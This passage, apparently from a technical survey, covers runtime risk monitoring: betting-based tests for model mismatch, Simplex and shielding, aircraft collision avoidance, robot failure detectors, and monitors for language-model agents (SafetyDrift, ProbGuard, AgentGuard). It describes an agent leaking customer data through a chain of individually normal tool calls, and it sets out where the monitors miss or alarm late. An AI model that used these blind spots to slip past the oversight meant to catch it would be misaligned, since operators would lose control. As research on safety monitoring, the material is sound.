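Pooling all states into one score speeds up learning but can completely hide a mismatch. Suppose the predicted probability of success in the corridor is 0.75. A success then scores 0.125 and a slip 1.125, so the average is 0.375 if the prediction is right. In the wind, the average is 0.175 for moves to the right and 0.575 for moves to the left. If the agent chooses each direction half the time, the overall average is again 0.375, the same as without wind. A monitor that uses only the scores could not detect this mismatch, however much data it collected.

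A compromise is to use features that transitions in different cells share, such as the agent's position before and after the move. Kurečka and colleagues compared the approaches in a corridor of 13 cells with an agent that chose left 90% of the time, so that the errors did not cancel out. The table gives the average number of steps to an alarm at α = 0.05.

| Monitor | Best fixed setting | Learning during the run |
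|---|---|---|
| Knows the true probabilities | 130 | – |
| Coordinates as features | 175 | 350 |
| Brier score | 650 | 1,200 |
| Separate transitions | – | 2,100 |

### Mixing many bettors

The coordinate monitor in the table is a *mixture of linear monitors*, which Kurečka and colleagues propose. Each linear monitor gives an outcome the weight exp(φ · θ), where φ is the outcome's list of features and θ is a list of parameters. To turn the weights into a fair bet, the program scales them to a probability distribution q, finds the admitted distribution p* closest to q, and uses q(x)/p*(x) as the payoff for outcome x. If q is admitted, every payoff is 1 and the monitor bets nothing at that step.

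The mixture runs 300 such monitors with randomly drawn parameters, gives each an equal share of the starting wealth, and raises an alarm when their total wealth reaches 1/α. Monitors that bet well end up with most of the wealth, so the mixture learns without a separate training step. The total is always at least 1/300 of what the best monitor would have if run alone with all the starting wealth. In the worst case, that monitor's log wealth when run alone would have to exceed the alarm threshold of ln(1/α) by ln(300) ≈ 5.7 before the mixture raises an alarm.

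Kurečka and colleagues prove that a mixture over all possible parameters falls short of any fixed θ by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. The mixture therefore detects a mismatch about as fast as the best linear monitor when α is very small. That monitor may still be poor if the features are irrelevant. The theorem also does not strictly cover a mixture over a sample of 300 parameters.

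### The 2026 evaluation

Kurečka and colleagues tested the monitors on 925 combinations of system and model from 23 environments. Eighteen of the environments were Markov chains from a standard benchmark collection, the largest with nearly 19 million states, and their models were distorted copies. The other five were grids and corridors with a wind that the models left out. They ran each combination 300 times for 10,000 steps, with α = 0.05.

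In the 148 combinations where the model was right, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Where the model was wrong, Kurečka and colleagues counted only the 210,221 runs on which a monitor with access to the true probabilities raised an alarm. Of these, the mixture missed 5.0%, the scoring-rule monitor 15.8% and the transition-by-transition monitor 21.5%. The mixture raised its alarm earlier than the scoring-rule monitor on 35% of runs and later on 12%. It was earlier than the transition-by-transition monitor on 20% and later on 12%, and most of the remaining runs were ties.

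These percentages leave out the hardest cases. In roughly a tenth of the runs with a real mismatch, even the monitor that was given the true probabilities raised no alarm within 10,000 steps.

The choice of features made the largest difference. On the windy grids and corridors, the mixture with coordinates detected nearly twice as many mismatches as the mixture without them, 3 times as many as the scoring-rule monitor and 5.6 times as many as the transition-by-transition one. But the winds in these tests always blew in one direction, which is the kind of error that coordinates reveal. An engineer who does not know what may go wrong would not know which features to choose. The monitors were fast enough for most uses, averaging at most 6.5 milliseconds per step in the slowest environment.

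### Hidden states and open choices

The monitors in these experiments observed the full state. The theory also covers partial observation, where x is the next sensor report, but the monitor then needs the set of distributions over reports that the model allows after a trace.

For the MDPs of Junges and colleagues, the trace-risk calculation can show whether a bet is fair. Let r(s) be the highest expected payoff at the next step if the system is now in state s. The trace risk is then the highest expected payoff over all schedulers, and the bet is fair if the trace risk is at most 1. If the trace risk is higher, dividing all payoffs by it makes the bet fair.

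However, the monitor's bets can gain less when the model leaves choices open. In the two-state example, the scheduler could make the observation x appear with any probability from 0.01 to 1. A fair bet of 1 can then pay back at most 1 for x and about 1.01 for y, so hardly any sequence of reports counts as evidence against the model.

### Mismatches that matter for safety

Not every error in a model affects the risk. Henzinger and colleagues give an example in which the model contains a group of safe states that the system can never leave. In reality, the system can leave them and reach an unsafe state. From one starting state, the model gives a 0.9 probability of staying safe, but the true probability is 0. Another unmodelled transition stays within the safe group and is harmless. Their *weighted* monitor gives more weight to transitions out of the group, and in a small experiment it detected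 the dangerous mismatch earlier than the unweighted monitor.

Another option is to test only the safety proof, for instance a barrier function B like those of Feng and colleagues. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) bet against the condition that B does not increase on average. Each step multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ · (B(next state) − B(current state)), where the stake λ is small enough to keep the wealth from going negative. The monitor needs no list of admitted distributions. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm means the barrier condition has lost statistical support, not that the system is about to become unsafe.

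Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, apply the same idea to a wider class of proofs. In their example, a robot starts 10 units from its target and moves 0.01 forwards or backwards at each step. According to the proof, the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. On a slope between 7 and 3 units from the target, the real robot slips more often than assumed in the proof. The robot takes about 600 steps to reach the slope. Until then the proof's condition holds, so the monitor can only lose wealth on average. Giacobbe and colleagues found that betting strategies detect such local violations better when they give more weight to recent observations and to observations from nearby states.

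### Relying on the model in the meantime

If the model is wrong, the risk monitor uses the wrong probabilities until the test raises an alarm. Suppose an agent in the windy corridor keeps trying to move left, and there is a hazard three cells to its right. According to the model, the probability of slipping into the hazard in the next three steps is at most 0.35³, or 4.3%. In the wind it is 0.45³, or 9.1%. A risk monitor with a threshold of 5% would give no warning, and even the best bet takes about 141 attempted moves to the left to detect that the model is wrong. The absence of an alarm from the test is therefore weak evidence that the risk figures are right, especially early in a run.

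Many runs are too short for the monitor to raise an alarm. With payoffs of 1.1 and 0.4, the wealth after a run of 20 steps is at most 1.1^20, or about 6.7, which is below the threshold of 20. The monitor can carry its wealth over between runs, and the limit α then applies to the whole series. Carrying wealth over would reveal a camera fault that affects every landing, but only after several landings had relied on the faulty model. It also would not help with a fault that appears only once.

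The alarm takes longer if the model fits at first and fails later. If the corridor has no wind for 100 steps, the logarithm of the monitor's wealth falls to about −16, so the alarm comes about 420 steps after the wind starts instead of 67. To shorten this delay, Giacobbe and colleagues let new bettors start at later times. If 1% of the initial wealth goes to a bettor that starts at step 100, the delay drops to about 170 steps.

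*E-detectors* (2022) presents a general method for detecting such changes, with explicit upper bounds on the average delay. Such methods often limit how frequently false alarms occur rather than the probability of ever raising one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that the latter, stricter guarantee often means a longer delay.

If the length of the run is known in advance, the monitor can also use a threshold below 1/α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to compute one, but the false-alarm limit may fail if monitoring continues past the planned end. Cao and colleagues vary the threshold during the run, and their settings for earlier detection have a higher bound on false alarms.

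An operator can also respond in stages, since Ville's inequality holds for every level of wealth. In the corridor, the wealth reaches 4 after about 31 steps, compared with 67 steps to reach 20. If the model is right, the probability of ever reaching 4 is at most 25%. That may be acceptable if the first response is only to widen the model's intervals.

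## From alarm to intervention in vehicles, robots and learned controllers

An alarm makes a system safer only if it leads to an action that prevents the harm. A plane can abort its landing, a robot can brake, and an artificial pancreas can stop delivering insulin. The designer has to decide what takes over after an alarm, how early the alarm must come, and how much risk justifies the interruption.

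### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often want to use a controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, such as a neural network. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha published a way to do this safely, now called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

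- an *advanced controller*, which does the job well but may be unsafe
- a *baseline controller*, which is simple enough to verify
- a *decision module*, which monitors the system and chooses which controller is in charge

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the baseline controller doesn't have to perform the advanced controller's task. For a delivery robot, stopping may be enough.

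Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, explain the arrangement with a small rover that drives to a target among obstacles. Its baseline controller begins by braking as hard as it can. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the baseline controller is certain to keep the rover safe. Every tenth of a second, the following happens:

1. The advanced controller proposes an acceleration.
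2. The decision module simulates the rover for one time step with that acceleration.
3. If the resulting state is in the recoverable region, the rover carries out the proposal.
4. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over immediately, while the rover is still in the region.

A rover that starts in the recoverable region never leaves it, because step 3 only permits moves that stay inside and the baseline controller, by definition, keeps the rover inside. This holds for any advanced controller, even a badly trained network.

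The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, so its longest braking distance is 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres. It has to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and Phan and colleagues add 0.01 metres for obstacles that protrude between two sensors. The rover is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away at full speed, or 0.26 metres away at half speed.

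In the original architecture, the advanced controller stayed off until somebody switched it back on. Phan and colleagues return control to it automatically once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. That threshold includes an extra 0.4 metres, the distance the rover covers in five steps at full speed, to keep control from switching back and forth. While the baseline controller drives, the program also retrains the neural network, with a large penalty for each proposed action that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region.

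The baseline controller had to step in during 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the improvement may be smaller in new surroundings.

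For more complicated machines, the hard part is finding the recoverable region. If the designer's estimate is too small, the baseline controller takes over needlessly, and if it is too large, the safety argument fails. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes several approaches. In some, designers work out simple switching conditions in advance. In others, the system checks a proposed sequence of commands during the run and uses a stored safe plan if the check takes too long.

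In the neural version, the two sides interact only in low-level control, whereas in the later *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the learned and verified components cooperate on perception. Another later version, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), extends the monitor's checks to whether a high-level command leaves a car able to finish its mission, for example whether it can still reach its checkpoints within the remaining budget.

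### Intervening while the fallback can still work

A monitor can predict a crash correctly but too late to prevent it. Suppose the rover is driving at full speed towards a wall, and its monitor raises an alarm when a collision is 0.2 seconds away. The rover is then 0.16 metres from the wall but needs 0.2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.36 metres per second. The alarm has to come while the fallback can still succeed, so the monitor should estimate the risk of leaving the recoverable region, which happens before a crash.

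The artificial pancreas in the same paper has an even weaker fallback, which can turn off the insulin pump but cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. The decision module therefore has to check a dose before the pump delivers it. When Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the controller, it produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it produced none.

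Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers observe the full state. With noisy sensors, it is uncertain whether the system is still recoverable, but the trace risk can measure the risk that it is not or soon will not be. Let r(s) be the highest probability of leaving the recoverable region at the next step from state s, or 1 if s is already outside. The baseline controller takes over when the trace risk exceeds λ.

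If the model is right, the probability of losing the fallback at any one step without a prior takeover is then at most λ. With λ = 0.001, these probabilities can add up to as much as 10% over 100 steps, so a long mission needs a much lower threshold than a short one.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let L be the loss from a failure, C the cost of intervening, and R the probability of failure if nobody intervenes. Suppose that intervening always prevents the failure. Continuing then has an expected loss of R · L, while intervening costs C, so intervening is worthwhile when

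R · L > C, which means R > C/L.

The threshold is therefore λ = C/L. If a failure is a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, λ is 0.001, and the system should intervene even though 99.9% of such cases would have ended well without intervention. C must include any danger from the intervention itself, such as a rear-end collision after sudden braking.

If the intervention prevents only a fraction e of failures, the threshold rises to C/(e · L). In the example, it is 0.002 for e = 0.5 and 0.01 for e = 0.1. Below e = 0.001, no risk is high enough to justify intervening. The fraction e often falls as the danger grows, because the best time to brake has passed.

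Since e can vary by state, the designer can include it in the state-risk function by defining r(s) as how much intervening in state s reduces the probability of failure. Suppose a crash has probability 0.5 in one state and the fallback can always prevent it, while in another state a crash is certain whatever the system does. A monitor that measures only crash risk gives the second state twice the score of the first. With the new definition, r is 0.5 in the first state and 0 in the second. The threshold stays at C/L, provided the fallback never increases the probability of failure.

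This rule compares intervening now with never intervening. Usually a system can also wait for another observation, which may show that the danger was not real. Waiting is worthwhile if the fallback will work almost as well one step later. Comparing these options requires planning ahead.

### When the risk is a worst-case bound

The trace risk of an MDP is the highest risk over all schedulers. If it is below C/L, the true risk is too, so continuing is the right decision. If it is above C/L, the true risk may still be below that threshold, in which case intervening has a higher expected cost than continuing. The threshold C/L therefore minimises the worst expected cost for the current trace, but not the average cost over many runs.

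The difference can be large, as in the two-state system where the monitor raised an alarm on every run. That system was in danger in 1% of runs, but the trace risk was 1 after either observation. Suppose the loss from intervening, C, is a twentieth of the loss from a failure, L. A system that follows the monitor intervenes on every run and loses 0.05L each time, while the expected loss without a monitor is 0.01L per run.

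Raising the threshold would not help here because the trace risk is already at its maximum, but better information about the open choices would. If the safe state must produce each of the two observations at least 10% of the time, the highest risk falls to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.099), or about 0.048, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the system would never intervene.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

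ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, chooses actions using their costs and a belief over the current state. It is the planned successor to TCAS II, the system that large passenger aircraft carry today. TCAS II first gives a traffic advisory, which warns the pilots that another aircraft is nearby. If the threat grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

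TCAS II extrapolates the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and applies fixed rules to the predicted time and distance of their closest approach. But pilots do not always behave as the rules assume. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS issued an instruction to climb to one crew and an instruction to descend to another. The first crew instead followed air traffic control's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

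*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how ACAS X replaces these rules with an MDP. The MDP may have as many as 10 million states, each giving the positions and velocities of the aircraft. The actions are the possible advisories, or no advisory. A near collision carries a large penalty and an advisory a small one, with further penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb or descent.

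A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each state and each action, it adds the cost of the action to the average cost of the next states. In 2012, the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

During the flight, the system updates its belief every second and uses it to look up the best action. In simplified form, it picks the action a with the lowest expected cost,

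sum over states s of bel(s) · cost(s, a).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision costs 1,000, an advisory costs 1, and an advisory prevents 95% of collisions. If the aircraft are on a collision course with probability 0.002, doing nothing has an expected cost of 2. Issuing an advisory has an expected cost of 1 + 0.002 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1.1, so the system issues it. The two expected costs are equal at a probability of about 0.00105, which is the threshold C/(e · L) given earlier.

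In the real table, the cost of issuing no advisory at a given moment also reflects the fact that the system can still issue one later. In a simplified model in which both aircraft fly level, the best action with less than five seconds to a possible collision is to issue no advisory, because an advisory would still have its cost and the pilot would have hardly any time to follow it. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the current version of TCAS II similarly doesn't reverse an advisory in the last four seconds, because the pilot would have little chance of responding correctly.

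Unlike the monitor of Junges and colleagues, ACAS X assigns probabilities to the other pilot's behaviour. The choices left open in its model are its own advisories, and it picks the best one instead of assuming the worst. If the model assumed that the other aircraft would make the worst possible manoeuvre, ordinary traffic would trigger far too many alerts.

The Air Current reports that ACAS X reduces nuisance alerts by 65% and the risk of a midair collision by 20%. Only about 65% of pilots follow an instruction to climb and 70% an instruction to descend, according to figures from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and studies suggest that pilots respond more often when there are fewer false alarms. Each false alarm may therefore make pilots less likely to respond to the next real one, an effect that the simple threshold formula leaves out.

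When an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington on January 29, 2025, the jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) had detected the threat but could not intervene. The collision, at about 300 feet, killed 67 people. TCAS gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier but no instruction to climb or descend, because it suppresses these instructions below 900 feet on a descending aircraft to avoid nuisance alerts. Pilots are instructed not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

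*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) reports that in accident investigators' simulations, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, would have warned the jet's crew eight seconds earlier. However, ACAS Xa suppresses instructions at the same altitudes as TCAS. When the investigators lowered that altitude limit to 300 feet in the simulation, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

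ACAS X is not yet in service on airliners. The European Union (2025) now lets large turbine-powered aeroplanes carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS II. The FAA approved the technical standard for ACAS Xa in 2020 but has yet to certify a commercial product, according to the Air Current. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) quotes a manufacturer who doesn't expect ACAS Xa to be in use before 2035 to 2040, unless Congress speeds up the process. The reported benefits therefore come from tests and simulations.

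### Shielding

A Simplex system temporarily hands control to the fallback, whereas a *shield* leaves the agent in control and blocks only its unsafe actions. The designer computes in advance which actions are safe in each state, usually by model checking. If the agent proposes any other action, the shield replaces it with a safe one.

Under partial observation, the shield can't determine which state's list to use. The strictest solution is to allow only actions that are safe in every possible state. Suppose a robot is next to a hole but can't determine whether the hole is on its left or right. Moving either way could put it in the hole, so the shield can only let it stay or go back. If neither is possible, no action is left. The shield therefore has to look further ahead and keep the robot out of situations in which the possible states have no safe action in common.

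A less strict shield allows an action if its risk, given the belief, is below a threshold. This requires either correct sensor error rates or, as in Scarbro and Mangal's method, a set of beliefs that covers every error rate consistent with the data. Phan and colleagues warn that reconstructing the full state from past observations is error-prone.

Shielding during training also affects what a reinforcement-learning agent learns. Phan and colleagues used two learning algorithms to train agents to balance an inverted pendulum. In some training runs, the program replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained the agent on the replacement. In others, it penalized the agent for the unrecoverable action and then ended the attempt safely. Afterwards, they tested each agent without help, ending a run when the agent proposed an unrecoverable action.

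| Training method | Test runs with an unrecoverable action | Average length of a run (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by the baseline controller's action | 1,000 of 1,000 | about 15 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 1,000 of 1,000 | 2 or 14, depending on the algorithm |
| Penalty for the unrecoverable action | 0 of 1,000 | 500 (the maximum) |

The agents with replaced actions never learned that their proposals were bad, so they would have depended on the shield permanently, and an error in its model would have left them unprotected. The penalised agents had learned to avoid the danger themselves. The pendulum is a simple system, though, and both methods required information about which actions were unrecoverable.

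### Learned risk estimates

For many tasks, nobody has a model from which to compute a recoverable region or a list of safe actions. A *safety critic* is a neural network that learns to estimate the risk from data. Given the current observation and a proposed action, it predicts the probability that the agent will eventually fail if it takes that action and then behaves as usual. A system can use the critic much like a shield, blocking every action whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

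The estimate has no guarantee outside the situations in the training data, and it can become outdated if the agent's behaviour changes. Searching for an action that passes the check makes errors more likely to matter. If an agent proposes a hundred actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, the critic may well be underestimating that action's risk.

Phan and colleagues describe a related method, a "safety layer" that changes each proposed action as little as possible to meet a safety constraint. It has no formal guarantees because it learns an approximation of the constraint from data. A learned check can still be useful, but its error rates have to be measured by testing, and such tests now exist for robots.

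### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Many recent robots run on *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These robots usually fail by dropping an object or making no progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor with two detectors. One measures whether the policy's planned actions change erratically over time, and the other uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is still making progress with its task. Combining detectors catches more kinds of failure but can also produce more false alarms, since two detectors with a 5% false-alarm rate each could have a combined rate of up to 10%.

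Other monitors examine the policy's internal activity. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports trials on real robots running the π0.5 model. On a task with a stove, the best monitor detected 8 of 11 failures and raised a false alarm in 1 of 8 successful attempts. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the human operator stopped the attempt. On a task with cups, it detected 8 of 14 failures, including all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first.

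One false alarm in 8 successes is a rate of 13%, but with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 50%. An operator would need many more trials to know whether the monitor is worth using.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this question in simulation with two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy at regular points during each run, then restarted several times from each saved point. Each restart either let the policy continue or first ran a short recovery script in which the robot pauses, usually lets go of any object it holds, and pulls back. This showed how late in a run each response could still lead to success.

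OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 runs on a set of tasks with disturbances. Only 14 of those runs had a saved point from which simply continuing gave an estimated success rate of at least 50%. Adding the recovery script as a second option raised the number to 34. In the other 32 runs, neither option reached 50% from any saved point, so even a perfect alarm could only have saved time by ending the attempt.

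The median last chance to use the script came at step 64 of 220. One monitor, which raises an alarm when the robot's hand has not moved for some time, detected 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133. The script also did not always help. In tests with artificially weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, it reduced the number of recoverable failures, in one case from 50 to 43 out of 51.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it is worth stopping the robot and starting again after an alarm. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of the time a typical successful run takes at 0.1. Without a monitor, about 137 of 1,000 attempts fail, each after running for the full 220 steps. Their figures for the same monitor give roughly the following results for 1,000 attempts.

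| Effect of the monitor | Attempts | Cost per attempt (resets) | Total (resets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a failing attempt early | 121 | saves 0.09 | saves 11 |
| Stops an attempt that would have succeeded | 63 | adds 1.24 | adds 78 |

A false alarm sets the robot back by more than one reset because the robot has to repeat the task and may fail the next time. To break even, the monitor needed a false-alarm rate of about 1% or less, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a rate of about 3% or less.

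These limits are low because the calculation counts only the time lost to a failure and a reset that the robot would have needed anyway. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and a timely stop prevented that damage, the same monitor would save about 131 resets and add about 88, so it would be worth using. More frequent failures also make a monitor more worthwhile. On a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, one of the learned monitors slightly reduced the total cost.

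The monitors had favourable scores on standard detection measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none clearly led to smaller losses than never intervening in any of the 15 settings. One common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen successful one. All failed runs in this study lasted until the time limit, so counting steps alone gave a perfect AUROC of 1. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used only the early part of each run, the AUROC of the monitor for stalled movement fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

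Thresholds also transferred badly to new tasks. For a learned monitor that reads the policy's internal activity, a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms gave an average of 26.5% on new tasks. An engineer who derives a threshold from costs therefore still has to measure the false-alarm rate under the conditions in which the robot will work. The study covers two policies in simulation. It also uses a single fixed recovery script, so a better recovery method could make the same alarms more valuable.

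## Risk monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task by choosing a series of tool calls, such as reading a file, running a program or sending an email. Many safety checks assess one action at a time, but some harms come only from a combination of actions. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves them in a working file and sends the result through an external email service. Each step is normal for this task, but together they leak raw customer data.

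### Forecasts and checks on single actions

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules turn this record into one of five levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated a Markov chain over these levels from 285 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet, with separate transition probabilities for four types of task. At each step, the monitor looks up the probability of reaching "violated" within a fixed number of further steps. The limit is needed because every run of the chain eventually reaches "violated".

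They tested the monitor on 72 other runs, of which 38 ended in a violation.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain for the task type | 36 of 38 | 4 of 34 |
| Keyword rule for risky tools | 17 of 38 | 19 of 34 |
| Language model judging each action alone | 20 of 38 | 13 of 34 |
| Language model judging the last few actions | 22 of 38 | 16 of 34 |

The type of task accounts for nearly all of the Markov chain's advantage. In the whole dataset, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging runs. A rule that raised an alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling run would detect 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raise a false alarm on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The Markov chain detected 95% of violations and raised a false alarm on 12%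 of safe runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that monitors should take the type of task into account, but only weak evidence that forecasting risk at each step helps.

The labels are also rough, because the program that assigned them relied mostly on which tool and file were involved and could not check whether the agent had removed the personal details before sending an email.

### How ProbGuard works

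*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also forecasts risk with a Markov chain. The method was first published as Pro2Guard, and the figures below come from the August 2026 version. In the paper's example, a household robot is cooking dinner when its owner asks it to fetch a parcel. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving is safe at first, but the robot has to turn back before the ten minutes are over.

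The method has four steps:

1. An expert chooses *predicates*, which are yes-or-no questions about the situation. Here they are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination of answers is an abstract state.
2. The program records runs of the agent and counts how often each abstract state follows each other one. In the stove example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on at the next step with probability 31/184, or about 17%.
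3. The model checker PRISM computes, for each abstract state, the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.
4. During a run, the monitor determines the current abstract state and intervenes if its probability of staying safe is below a chosen minimum.

In the terms used so far, the state risk r(s) is 1 minus the probability of staying safe, so a minimum safety probability of 0.9 corresponds to a threshold λ of 0.1.

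Rare transitions may be missing from the recorded runs, so for the household models, the program adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. If a state has four possible successors and none of its 30 recorded visits led to the unsafe one, the estimated probability of that transition is 1/34, or about 3%, instead of 0.

ProbGuard can either halt the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning includes the safety rule, the current state, and the dangerous transition with its probability. After a warning, the language model still chooses the next action.

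### ProbGuard in the household

Wang and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. Their agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and they learned each task's Markov chain from 30 runs.

| Response | Minimum probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
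| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

The warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting at the same minimum reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but kept only about 18% of the completion. Per hundred runs, halting prevented 11.5 more unsafe runs than the warning did but completed 37.3 fewer tasks. Halting is therefore better only if an unsafe run is more than about 3.3 times as bad as an unfinished task, which is clearly true when the risk is a kitchen fire but not when it is a misplaced cup.

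These figures compare ProbGuard with having no monitor. Wang and colleagues also compared it with AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor for agents, and report that ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer language-model tokens because it stops bad plans earlier. They give no rate of unsafe runs for AgentSpec, so the experiment does not show whether the forecast prevents more harm than well-written rules would.

### ProbGuard on the road

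The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Wang and colleagues included it to show that the method works for any agent whose states the monitor can observe. For traffic rules with a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light, the program adds a countdown to the abstract state.

The table compares ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close the car's speed, distance and other signals are to breaking a rule. It gives each monitor's average warning time before a violation, in seconds, with REDriver at its most sensitive setting.

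| Scenario | ProbGuard, minimum 0.3 | ProbGuard, minimum 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Red light, second | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Red light, third | 6.22 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Collision, first | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Collision, second | 12.57 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 100% | not given |

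With a minimum of 0.3, ProbGuard gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning and raised no false alarms. But in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, and a hundredth of a second is too short for a car to stop. The longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. The false-alarm rate was already 75% at a minimum of 0.5.

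In three scenarios, REDriver gave more warning than the setting that produced no false alarms. It gave less in two and the same in two. It is impossible to tell which monitor is better without knowing REDriver's false-alarm rate.

### Speed and sample size

Calculating a risk from scratch for the household agent took about 430 milliseconds. ProbGuard instead stores the probability for every abstract state in advance, which cut the time to below 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states. The driving monitor took about 100 milliseconds. Both times are short compared with how long a language model usually takes to choose an action.

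The small number of training runs is a bigger concern. If none of 30 runs ends in a violation, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Wang and colleagues calculated how many runs would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the computed probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, and the driving models between 185 and 1,016 for a weaker guarantee that covers only the monitored property. They say the experiments were meant to test whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data, and that certifying the models would be a separate task.

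### AgentGuard

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a program that learns an MDP while the agent works, whereas ProbGuard's Markov chain stays fixed once the agent is in use. A developer lists the states and actions, and the program logs each tool call as a transition between two states. It updates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies and regularly passes the model to Storm, the model checker that Junges and colleagues also used. If a result crosses a limit, the program can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

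Koohestani applies it to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs using 14 tools. The states are stages of the work, such as understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. The model checker computes the highest probability of a successful fix and the lowest expected number of steps before the run ends. If this minimum is very high, the agent is probably repeating itself without making progress.

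The open choices in this MDP are the agent's tool calls, so computing the highest probability of success means assuming that the agent always makes the best call. Suppose one tool leads to a fix with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.2, and the agent picks the worse one 75% of the time. Storm would return 0.6, although the agent succeeds in only 30% of cases. For a safety check, the developer would have to compute the highest probability of failure instead.

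AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or running times. Learning during use is also unreliable at the start, because a failure that has not happened yet gets an estimated probability of 0 if the probabilities are plain observed frequencies. Koohestani also notes that developers have to define the states by hand and that rechecking the whole model could become slow for complex agents. A follow-up, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), builds the abstract states from execution logs.

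### Bounding the risk of a chain of tool calls

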